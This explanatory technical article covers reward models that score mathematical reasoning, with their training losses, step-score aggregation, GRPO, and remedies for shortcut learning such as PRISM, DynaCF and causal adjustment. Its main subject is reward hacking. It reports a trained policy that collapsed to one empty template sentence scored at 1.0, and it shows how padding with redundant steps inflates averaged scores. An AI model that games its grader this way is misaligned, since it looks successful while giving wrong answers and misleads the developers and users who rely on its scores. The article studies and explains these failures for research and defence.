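# Scalar reward models as judges of reasoning: shortcuts, failure under optimisation, and defences

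## How a scalar reward model grades reasoning

A reward model is a model trained to score another model's output, in place of a human reader or a check against a known answer. A scalar reward model returns a single number with no written justification. Developers of large language models use these scores to pick the best of several candidate answers and to train the answering model further. The technique spread around 2022 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Grading reasoning is more demanding because a solution to a mathematics problem can read well and still be wrong. A useful score therefore has to depend on the solution's logic, regardless of its style.

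An easy word problem asks how far Jeff walks each week if he works 3 miles from home and walks there and back five times. One candidate solution is a single line, "3 × 2 × 5 = 30", which is correct. Another has four tidy steps. It restates the distance, notes that each working day includes a walk there and a walk home, multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15, and concludes that Jeff walks 15 miles a week. The third step leaves out the walk home. If a reward model scored the single line 0.80 and the four steps 0.85 (invented numbers), picking the higher-scoring solution would mean picking the wrong answer, and training a model on these scores would teach it to write like the second solution.

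Real scorers make similar mistakes, and worse ones. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, using only an open reward model's score as the reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork-o1-Open-PRM as scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The solutions became elaborate but remained flawed. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as scorer, the trained model eventually answered every problem with the same sentence, which promised to solve it step by step, and included no mathematics. This response received a score of 1.0, and accuracy was 0%.

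### From a language model to a number

A language model's last layer turns its internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear "head", which maps the same representation to one number. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained only the new head for three epochs, then all the parameters for one more epoch at a learning rate a hundred times smaller. This caution makes sense because the head depends on representations that the model learned for predicting text. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that training for the new task can distort those representations and weaken the scorer on unfamiliar material.

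What the head learns depends on the labels. Where the data consist of preference pairs, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $y^+$ be the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The model treats the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ as a function of the gap between the two scores, and training minimises

$$L_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

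If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a question would not change it. The scores therefore rank the answers to one question but have no fixed meaning across questions.

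Reasoning tasks often come with a harder kind of label, correct or incorrect. Here the score lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy, with $c = 1$ for a correct solution and $c = 0$ for an incorrect one:

$$L_{CE} = -\big[\,c \log r + (1-c)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The score now estimates the probability that the solution is correct, so scores can be compared across questions if the estimates are accurate.

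Neither formula contains anything about reasoning. If the correct solutions in the training data also tend to be longer or better laid out, a head that measures length or layout will bring the loss down too. And the finished scorer gives little away about which of these it is doing, since all it produces is the number. (A generative judge, which writes an assessment before scoring, at least leaves a text to inspect.)

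### Whole solutions and single steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Its labels are easy to produce wherever an answer key exists, because a program can compare the final answer with the key, but they are coarse. *CAPO* (2025) describes two wrong solutions to the same problem, one with the right idea and an off-by-one slip at the end, the other irrelevant from its first line. A right-or-wrong reward penalises both equally. It also gives full marks to a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which matters just as much when the goal is to score reasoning.

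A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step, given the question and the steps before it. Its training loss is commonly the same cross-entropy, summed over steps. The labels are the expensive part. Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, as they did for PRM800K, the dataset on which Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer. The alternative is sampling, which needs no annotators but takes a lot of computation. A program cuts the solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it many times, and records how often the continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75.

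A human label records whether a step is correct, whereas a sampled label records whether it is promising. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), makes this distinction central to its account of PRMs. In Jeff's problem, an annotator would mark the third step wrong. A strong model continuing from that step might add the missing walk home in some of its attempts, and the sampled label would then be well above zero. Conversely, an annotator would accept a valid step that doesn't lead to a solution, but its sampled score would be low.

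Selecting or training on whole solutions still requires a rule for combining the step scores into one. Say a PRM gives Jeff's four steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.85. The low score correctly marks the error in the third step, and the high score after it goes to the fourth step, which does follow from the third. The correct one-line solution gets 0.80, as before.

| Rule | Four steps, wrong | Same, with three restatements scored 0.95 inserted early | One line, correct |
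|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The same four step scores can thus make the wrong solution win or clearly lose, depending on the rule used to combine them. The appropriate rule depends on what the PRM learned to predict. Tiwari and colleagues took the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of eventual success, and the minimum for the Qwen model, which looks for the first error. The last-step rule works only if the scorer carries an early error forward into its later scores, which is a strong assumption. Pan and colleagues note that models trained with cross-entropy may score later steps highly after a wrong start, because the loss treats each step as a separate classification problem. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives case studies in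 which PQM, a step scorer that learns to rank steps against one another, also keeps giving high rewards after a fatal error.

The other rules have costs of their own. Multiplying treats the step scores as independent probabilities and so punishes length: ten sound steps at 0.95 each come to 0.60. Averaging has the opposite weakness. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out the arithmetic for a solution of $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$. Inserting $m$ redundant steps with average score $\bar r_{ins}$ changes the overall score by

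$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{ins} - \bar r)$$

so padding pays whenever the padding scores better than the rest. In the table, three harmless restatements carry the wrong solution past the correct one. The minimum is immune to this particular trick, but it hangs everything on one step, and a single mistaken low score will sink a long and valid argument. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the best rule varied with the design of the PRM, so there is probably no general answer.

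### What developers do with the score

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N answers from the policy (the model whose answers the scorer grades) and keeps the one with the highest score. Cheng and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter PRM this way on 1,024 answers per question from another 7-billion-parameter model, combining the step scores with a softened version of the minimum. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time. Taking the most common of the 1,024 answers gave 57.4%, and choosing by score gave 62.6%. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, the three figures were 83.9%, 89.7% and 91.6%. So scores of this type do track correctness to some extent. Unlike a majority vote, choosing by score can select a correct answer that the policy rarely produces. It can also select a rare wrong answer that the scorer scores too highly, and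 a larger N makes such an answer more likely to appear among the samples.

Guided search scores a solution before it is finished. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps, the program keeps the few partial solutions with the highest scores, and the process repeats. The scorer has to judge unfinished work, so it is usually a PRM. Scoring mistakes are harder to undo than in best-of-N, because beam search discards a promising partial solution as soon as it scores badly. Some methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, reduce the damage by returning to branches they had set aside.

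Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Where a rule can compute the reward from a known answer or a passed test, developers can use that verifiable reward instead of a learned scorer. Many tasks have no such rule, and even where one exists, it normally checks only the end result.

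Maximising the score alone is a poor objective even if the score is perfect. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and in practice fluency and variety decline on the way there. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

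$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Jeff's wrong solution scores 0.05 higher than the correct one, so its odds against the correct solution grow by a factor of about 1.6 when $\beta = 0.1$ and about 148 when $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the move is an improvement. With enough optimisation, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

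Many of the experiments on reasoning use an algorithm named GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's reward becomes an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The older algorithm PPO needs an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group average. With scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, the advantages are about +1.2, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.2, so Jeff's fluent wrong solution would be reinforced most. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, the advantages would be the same if these four scores were squeezed proportionally into a band 0.003 wide. Differences too small to be meaningful can therefore affect the update as much as real ones.

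### Three things called collapse

Papers on these methods use "collapse" for at least three different failures. These failures occur in different places and need different fixes, so each has its own name here.

*Shortcut collapse* is a failure in which a scorer's score comes to depend mainly on surface features, such as length or format, that happened to accompany good answers in training. The nearest term in the theoretical literature is "Reward-Induced Manifold Collapse", from *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that training favours representations that encode a shortcut when the shortcut is much easier to learn than the real reasoning and predicts the reward so well that the reasoning adds nothing. This theorem covers models trained on outcome rewards, not the reward models that score them. Extending it to scorers requires the further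 step of treating the training label as the reward.

*Score saturation* occurs when a judge gives nearly the same score to every candidate. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "discriminative collapse" and describe it in open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As the policy improved, its answers became more similar and their scores fell within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Scoring the same answer repeatedly then produced about as much variation as scoring different answers. Their judge was a language model prompted to give scores, so the problem is not limited to models with a scalar head.

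In *training collapse*, the policy suddenly degenerates into repetitive, empty or template output. This can happen without a learned scorer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rule-checked mathematics and added a very small length penalty for wrong answers. After 1,200 steps, accuracy on a 500-problem test had fallen from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average response had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 901. They call this "reward collapse", although the reward was a fixed formula throughout. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) had already used the phrase for a different problem, in which a reward model late in training produces the same distribution of scores for every prompt.

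Good ranking does not protect against training collapse either. *ECHO* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained directly to rank lists of four options for a driving agent. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the right option first 99.5% of the time, but almost everything it generated degenerated into one repeated token. Fourteen of 17 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed under the same training.

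The failures can also reinforce one another, which is one reason their names get mixed up. In training, the policy collapsed to a stock sentence that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 1.0. The reward model did respond to mathematical content. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question and left the solution alone, the score dropped by 0.85 on average. But the model penalised errors, and an empty answer contains none. Once every answer in a group was the same sentence with the same score, GRPO had no difference in reward to move the policy away from it.

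## How reward models learn shortcuts, and training methods against it

A reward model learns from examples, which rarely determine what it should learn. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of solutions, each with one correct and one wrong. In 95 pairs the correct solution is also better formatted, with numbered steps and a clearly marked answer. In the other five it is worse formatted. A scorer based only on format would rank 95 pairs correctly, while one based on the reasoning would rank all 100 correctly. On a test set with the same proportions, the two scorers would be five points apart, and the developer could easily attribute that gap to noisy labels.

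The training loss separates them less than one might hope. Let a format-only scorer give the better formatted solution a lead of $g$ points. Its average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$0.95\,\log(1+e^{-g}) + 0.05\,\log(1+e^{g})$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.20 at $g = \log 19 \approx 2.94$, about 71% below the 0.69 of a scorer that gives the solutions equal scores.

Learning format also weakens the training signal for reasoning. The signal from each pair is proportional to the probability that the scorer still gives to the wrong ranking. This probability starts at one half for every pair, so the 100 pairs give a total signal of 50 towards the reasoning feature. Once the format lead has reached 2.94, the 95 easy pairs contribute 0.05 each and the five exceptions 0.95 each. The total is then 9.5, less than a fifth of what it was, and half of it comes from the five exceptions. The scorer has to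 learn the difference between format and reasoning from those five pairs, but a network with a billion parameters can memorise them instead.

If the correct solution were better formatted in all 100 pairs, even this weak signal would disappear. Both scorers would fit the data perfectly, and the outcome would depend on which feature was easier to learn.

### The shortcut screening theorem

Chen and colleagues give a formal account of that last case. They divide an input into reasoning features $C$ (the logical structure needed to derive the answer), shortcut features $S$, and noise. The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their theorem has two premises:

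$$R \perp C \mid S \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{C}_{opt}(S) \ll \mathcal{C}_{opt}(C)$$

In words, the reasoning adds nothing once the shortcut is known, and the shortcut is much easier to learn. $\mathcal{C}_{opt}$ is the number of examples that training needs to learn a feature to a given accuracy from random starting weights. It follows that training on outcome rewards admits a representation $Z^* \approx h(S)$ which suffices to predict the reward and which carries no information about the reasoning beyond what the shortcut already contains:

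$$I(Z^*; C \mid S) = 0$$

By the first premise, a representation of $S$ alone predicts the reward as well as a representation of both $S$ and $C$. Encoding $C$ as well is harder to learn and doesn't improve the prediction, so training favours $h(S)$. Because $h(S)$ depends only on $S$, it gives no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ already gives.

The main concern is the middle step, where Chen and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that gradient descent prefers the easier of two equally good solutions. The assumption is reasonable and has a good deal of empirical support, but without it the theorem shows only that a shortcut-only solution exists, not that training must reach it.

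In mathematics, where the reasoning normally determines whether a solution is correct, the first premise also requires the shortcut to be right every time. If $C$ determines $R$, then $R$ can be independent of $C$ given $S$ only when $S$ also determines $R$. The five exceptions break the premise, because knowing the format still leaves a 5% chance of picking the wrong solution, and knowing the reasoning removes it. Chen and colleagues state an approximate version, in which $C$ adds at most some small amount of information $\varepsilon$ about $R$ once $S$ is known, but they do not work out how $\varepsilon$ depends on the share of exceptions.

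Their second theorem concerns the amount of data. Suppose a shortcut holds in a share $\eta$ of all the kinds of problem a model may meet, and the model relies only on that shortcut. Its error on unfamiliar problems is then at least $(1-\eta)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the least loss it suffers where the shortcut fails. This bound does not depend on sample size, so a million pairs without exceptions to the shortcut are no better than a hundred. This is a good reason not to collect more of the same data, but only if the exceptions really are missing. A million pairs with 5% exceptions contain 50,000 from which the model can learn.

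Applying this to reward models remains an analogy, with the training label taking the place of $R$. The first premise carries over fairly well because it is a fact about the data. The second is less secure because Chen and colleagues define difficulty for a model starting from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model that may already represent a good deal of mathematics. Their experiments have the same mismatch, since the shortcut they use is the ordinary order of operations, which is easy only because the model learned it in pretraining.

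Those experiments used answering models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 472 competition problems rewritten under altered rules, such as addition before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with outcome supervision solved 79.2% of the original problems and 43.6% of the altered ones. This fits the theorem but is not direct evidence about scorers. Chen and colleagues address scorers most closely when they remark that process supervision still works with a flawed verifier, provided that the verifier's shortcuts and the policy's do not coincide. They do not prove this, and optimisation makes the condition harder to meet, because training on a scorer's output pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. The stock sentence that an open process reward model scored at 1.0 is an example of shortcuts that coincide.

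### Whether training has to end at the shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a much smaller system, a two-layer network, for which a proof is possible. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative by itself, so the network has to combine them, which makes the task a minimal stand-in for reasoning. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of cases. The remaining inputs are noise.

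When exceptions are very rare, training does end with the network relying on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for a $\lambda$ that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. The network's accuracy ends up close to 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to 0% where it disagrees, even with enough data to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. The mechanism resembles the one in the 100 pairs. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast, which gives the ordinary cases a large margin and a tiny loss, so little gradient remains for learning the real rule.

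A constant share of exceptions changes the outcome. The shortcut's lead then levels off at $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which for 5% exceptions is the familiar 2.94. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the real rule grows from that point at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, so with the rarer exceptions the real rule takes roughly three times as long to catch up. In simulations of a whole network with enough exceptions, several neurons picked up the rule at around step 500. For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and the simplified calculation, without a full proof.

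However, the network retained the shortcut. Some neurons ended up encoding the real rule and others the shortcut. It is plausible that reward models behave the same way, but this is far from established for networks a million times larger. If they do, a reward model could rank familiar pairs very well and still add a bonus for format. Ordinary accuracy tests would barely detect the bonus, and a policy trained on the score could still learn to produce the format that earns it.

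*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measured how common exceptions to a shortcut must be to keep agents trained with reinforcement learning from adopting it. The training data paired an irrelevant cue in the prompt with tasks that needed a search tool, and the researchers varied how reliable the pairing was. When at least 80% of the examples with the cue involved search, the agents clearly learned to search on mathematics problems that merely contained the cue. At 70% and below, the habit largely disappeared. The threshold may well differ for other cues and for scorers, but a shortcut that is right 95% of the time would be well above the one measured here.

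### What reward models memorise

Direct evidence about reward models comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They fine-tuned the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. For each pair they computed

$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{correct ranking} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct ranking} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

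A high value means the scorer ranks the pair correctly only after training on it. They then trained a small network to predict these values from 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and emotion, and from the datasets' records on users and models.

One of their two datasets, PRISM, contains conversations in which about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 language models. In this dataset, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written each answer. The scorers had learned to favour the style of particular models, roughly the same ones that people liked. They did much worse on unseen pairs where a person had rejected the favoured model's answer. They did better when those pairs were in the training data, because they had memorised the pairs as exceptions.

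The other dataset, Community Alignment, takes all its answers from a single model, so no such shortcut was available. Here the notable predictor was whether users had at most a secondary education. The scorers ranked this group's preferences much less accurately when the group was left out of training. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics, but almost all of its members had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which seems unrelated to answer quality.

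The reward models memorised the training pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer, but still preferred longer and more complex answers on unseen pairs. They learned these exceptions as individual cases, which did not correct their general preference for length. In PRISM, the pairs that depended most on memorisation had very brief preferred answers, some of them a single word.

The reward models also used memory unnecessarily on pairs where people's preference was already clear. The Bradley–Terry loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows, even when the ranking is already correct. Increasing the lead from 2 points to 4, for example, cuts a pair's loss from 0.13 to 0.02.

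The size of these effects is uncertain. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three epochs, although validation accuracy was best after one, which probably exaggerates memorisation. They also updated only about 2% of the parameters, which probably reduces it. A smaller rerun with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. The results are correlational and come from chat data. A mathematics dataset that mixes solutions from a strong and a weak model could easily have the same problem, because the strong model's style would predict correctness, but this is speculation.

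### Penalising known shortcuts: PRISM

The remedies below intervene at different points, and their developers tested them under very different amounts of optimisation pressure. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) evaluated their reward models only on static benchmarks, where the answers are fixed in advance. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) also used theirs to select chat responses and train chat models. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) used theirs to guide a search for solutions to mathematics problems. None of them ran reinforcement learning against the repaired scorer, in which the policy keeps changing and producing new answers that the scorer may misjudge.

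The method of Ye and colleagues is called PRISM, and it is unrelated to the dataset of the same name. It starts from a list of suspected shortcuts and measures every response on each of them. Length is a character count, and lexical diversity is the share of distinct words. A prompted GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. (Helpfulness is a strange thing to have on such a list, since it is much of what preference labels are supposed to record.)

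The method then compares the two responses in a pair. If $\Phi_j$ is the measurement of shortcut $j$, a kernel turns the difference into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y^+)-\Phi_j(y^-)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This similarity enters the training loss alongside a second term:

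$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

Two responses that match on every listed shortcut have $K=1$, so the scorer must separate them by an extra $\lambda_1$ points to reach the same loss. Responses that differ widely on the shortcuts have $K$ near 0, so their loss is close to the ordinary one. The first term thus puts slightly more weight on pairs where the listed shortcuts don't help. Ye and colleagues kept $\lambda_1$ at or below 0.1. At 0.1, a matched pair whose preferred response leads by 2 points produces a gradient only about 9% larger than under the ordinary loss.

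The kernel also reflects only that one solution is better formatted than the other, not whether the better-formatted one is correct. If format were the listed shortcut, the 95 ordinary pairs and the five exceptions would get the same $K$, and the exceptions would carry no more weight than before.

Most of the protection against the format shortcut therefore has to come from the second term, which penalises correlation between the score and each shortcut across a batch. But this term would also penalise a perfect judge of reasoning, whose scores would have a correlation of 0.90 with format in the 100 pairs because correct solutions are better formatted. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the penalty would be 0.081 for the perfect judge and 0.100 for a scorer that uses only format, so most of the penalty comes from a correlation already in the data.

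On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter PRISM model averaged 87.8%, against 84.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size. The gap was wider on the reasoning pairs, at 93.1% against 86.4%. The best competing method reached 87.0% overall and 92.3% on reasoning, so PRISM led it by less than one percentage point on both.

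RM-Bench is harder because it varies the style of the answers separately from their correctness. PRISM averaged 71.0% on it, against 70.1% for the best listed rival, and scored 70.8% on mathematics, ten points above that rival. The rivals were trained on different data, so these gains cannot be attributed entirely to the new loss. On the Hard split, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored 46.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while one listed rival reached 53.0%.

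Ye and colleagues also report that the PRISM scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. So a scorer can show near-zero correlation with every shortcut its developers measured and still prefer the wrong answer more often than not when that answer has the more appealing style. One possible reason is that PRISM's list of shortcuts did not include Markdown formatting, one of the styles RM-Bench varies.

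The evidence on how the scorer performs under optimisation is encouraging but limited. Ye and colleagues used it for best-of-8 selection and to label pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on ranked pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. On a chat benchmark, the resulting policies beat GPT-4's answers more often than those trained with competing reward models, and their answers stayed moderate in length. However, eight samples give a policy few chances to produce an answer that the scorer wrongly rates highly, and the tasks were not mathematical.

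### Measuring sensitivity during training: DynaCF

DynaCF checks whether the scorer relies on shortcut features, rather than penalising the features themselves. For each training pair, it uses rules to produce versions of the preferred response with the same content but a plainer style. The rules for mathematics are conservative. They remove greetings, headings and emphasis, keep every number, and discard any version that shares less than 85% of its tokens with the original.

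During training the current scorer grades each altered version too. If $m$ is the preferred response's original lead over the rejected one and $m_k$ is the lead of altered version $k$, the sensitivity of the pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The second part, with strength $\mu$, adds a penalty whenever the plainer version scores below the rejected response. The pair's weight in the Bradley–Terry loss is then $\max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$. If a solution scores 1.5 points above the rejected response, and still scores 1.4 above it without headings, the pair has a weight of 0.9. If removing the headings cuts the lead from 1.5 to 0.3, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1.

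In the 95 ordinary pairs of the 100, stripping the format from the correct solution removes the lead that a format-only scorer gives it, so those pairs lose most of their weight. In the five exceptions, the correct solution is already plain, so there is nothing to strip and the pairs keep their full weight. PRISM's kernel cannot treat the two groups differently in this way. As the format lead shrinks, the ordinary pairs regain some weight, and the two effects balance at a lead of about 0.87 points, down from 2.94. The method would therefore weaken the shortcut considerably in this example, but not remove it.

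Liu, Miao and colleagues trained scorers with 4 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench.

| Scorer | Training | Easy | Hard | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Bradley–Terry | 91.3 | 41.3 | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| 4 billion | DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion | Bradley–Terry | 90.3 | 49.8 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 71.0 | 74.2 |

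Each pair of rows has the same base model and training data, unlike the PRISM comparison on this benchmark, so the improvement probably comes from the method itself. Most of it is on the Hard split, as expected from a scorer that depends less on style. The gains on mathematics are under two points. Even after an 8.7-point improvement, the smaller scorer only performs at chance when style favours the wrong answer.

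When Liu, Miao and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter scorer fell to 38.5% on the Hard split, below the ordinary baseline. A scorer that has not yet learned any preferences has no shortcuts to detect, so the early weights are close to arbitrary. Recomputing the sensitivities throughout training added 12 to 13% overhead.

DynaCF has two gaps that bear on reasoning. It alters only the preferred response, so it misses cases where the surface of the rejected response drives the ranking. It also depends on the training data containing some exceptions to the shortcut. If the correct solution were better formatted in all 100 of 100 pairs, DynaCF would reduce the weight of every pair, and the scorer would still have no other pairs to learn from. Adding the altered versions as extra training pairs lowered scores when Liu, Miao and colleagues tried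 it, from 73.1% to 71.8% on RM-Bench at the stronger of two settings.

Another way to supply exceptions is to train on ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ on the surface. This trains the scorer to give the surface difference no weight. Adding 20 ties between a formatted and a plain correct solution to the original 100 pairs would lower the best format-only lead from 2.94 to 1.95. Ties cost money to collect and check, and some are more useful for training than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) therefore ranks a fixed pool of ties by how much each is estimated to affect the model's reliance on spurious features, and trains on as many of the top-ranked ones as the budget allows.

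### Editing a finished scorer: Causal Reward Adjustment

PRISM and DynaCF train outcome-style scorers from preference pairs, while Causal Reward Adjustment works on process reward models without changing their weights. Song and colleagues begin with a step that a process reward model scored at 0.973 although it required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute this error to confounding, in which certain stylistic patterns appear in reasoning steps and also lead annotators to give those steps better labels, so the scorer learns to treat the patterns as signs of correctness.

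To find such patterns, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the scorer, using 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared wrong steps that scored highly with all other steps, and selected the features whose average activity differed clearly between the two groups (an absolute $t$-statistic above 4).

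The correction asks what the scorer would have given the same step if the suspect feature had taken its usual range of values. With $Z$ as the feature and $X$ as the solution so far, the adjusted score is

$$\hat r(X) = \sum_z r(X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

The program overwrites the feature with each typical value, runs the rest of the scorer's calculation, and averages the resulting scores, weighted by how often each value occurs. For example, suppose a feature is present in half of all steps (these scores are also invented). A flawed step with the feature scores 0.90 as written and would score 0.40 without it, so its adjusted score is 0.65. A sound step without the feature scores 0.70 as written and would score 0.90 with it, so its adjusted score is 0.80. The adjustment therefore moves the sound step ahead of the flawed one.

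Song and colleagues tested this by using two 7-billion-parameter process reward models to guide a beam search over solutions from three policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. It rose in all twelve combinations of scorer, policy and dataset, although by as little as 0.3 points where accuracy was already near 97%. The search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions at every step, so this is a test under optimisation, and the only one of the three on mathematical reasoning. But it kept only four at a time, and the policies never changed.

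The adjustment lowered the scores of wrong but highly scored steps by only about 0.04 on average. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any interference with the scorer would have done the same. The comparison doesn't show what the selected features represent. The first group contains only wrong steps and the second contains mostly ordinary ones, so a feature that separates them might track a stylistic habit, a difficult topic on which the scorer is weak, or the error itself. Averaging out a feature that tracks the error would discard information necessary for scoring.

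The selection also reflects the mistakes that one set of policies made. A policy trained against the adjusted score could make different ones, and researchers would then have to redo the list of suspect features using its answers.

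## What reward models respond to when a solution is altered

Every remedy so far depends on finding out which features a scorer relies on. A perturbation test tries to do this without access to the scorer's weights. The tester changes one thing about a solution, scores it again and compares the two scores. The score should stay the same if the change affects only the wording, and fall if it breaks the logic. For example, rewriting Jeff's "3 × 2 × 5 = 30" as "5 × 2 × 3 = 30" should not change the score, but changing the 30 to 35 should lower it a lot.

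The test needs both halves because a scorer that gives every solution 0.7 passes the first perfectly, and a scorer that marks down anything unusual may well pass the second.

It is hard to test whether a reward model's score stays the same when quality does, because few edits leave quality exactly as it was. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, give the example of wrapping a response in quotation marks. This keeps the meaning but arguably worsens the style, so a slightly lower score would be fair. They therefore altered both responses in a pair and checked whether the model still ranked them in the same order.

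In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model can identify the correct solution from format alone. One of Wu and colleagues' 28 alterations swapped the two formats. They tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all near the top of the RewardBench rankings, and found that the swap could lower ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so format accounted for only part of the original result.

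Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. Altering the reasoning pairs lowered its accuracy by 15.8 points, compared with 20.7 for an ordinary reward model. On the unaltered pairs, it was 1.7 points less accurate than the ordinary model.

### Removing, swapping and renumbering the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, focused on changes that ought to matter. They tested two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models, one outcome and one process. The problems came from five datasets, ranging from school problems in GSM8K to competition problems in OlympiadBench.

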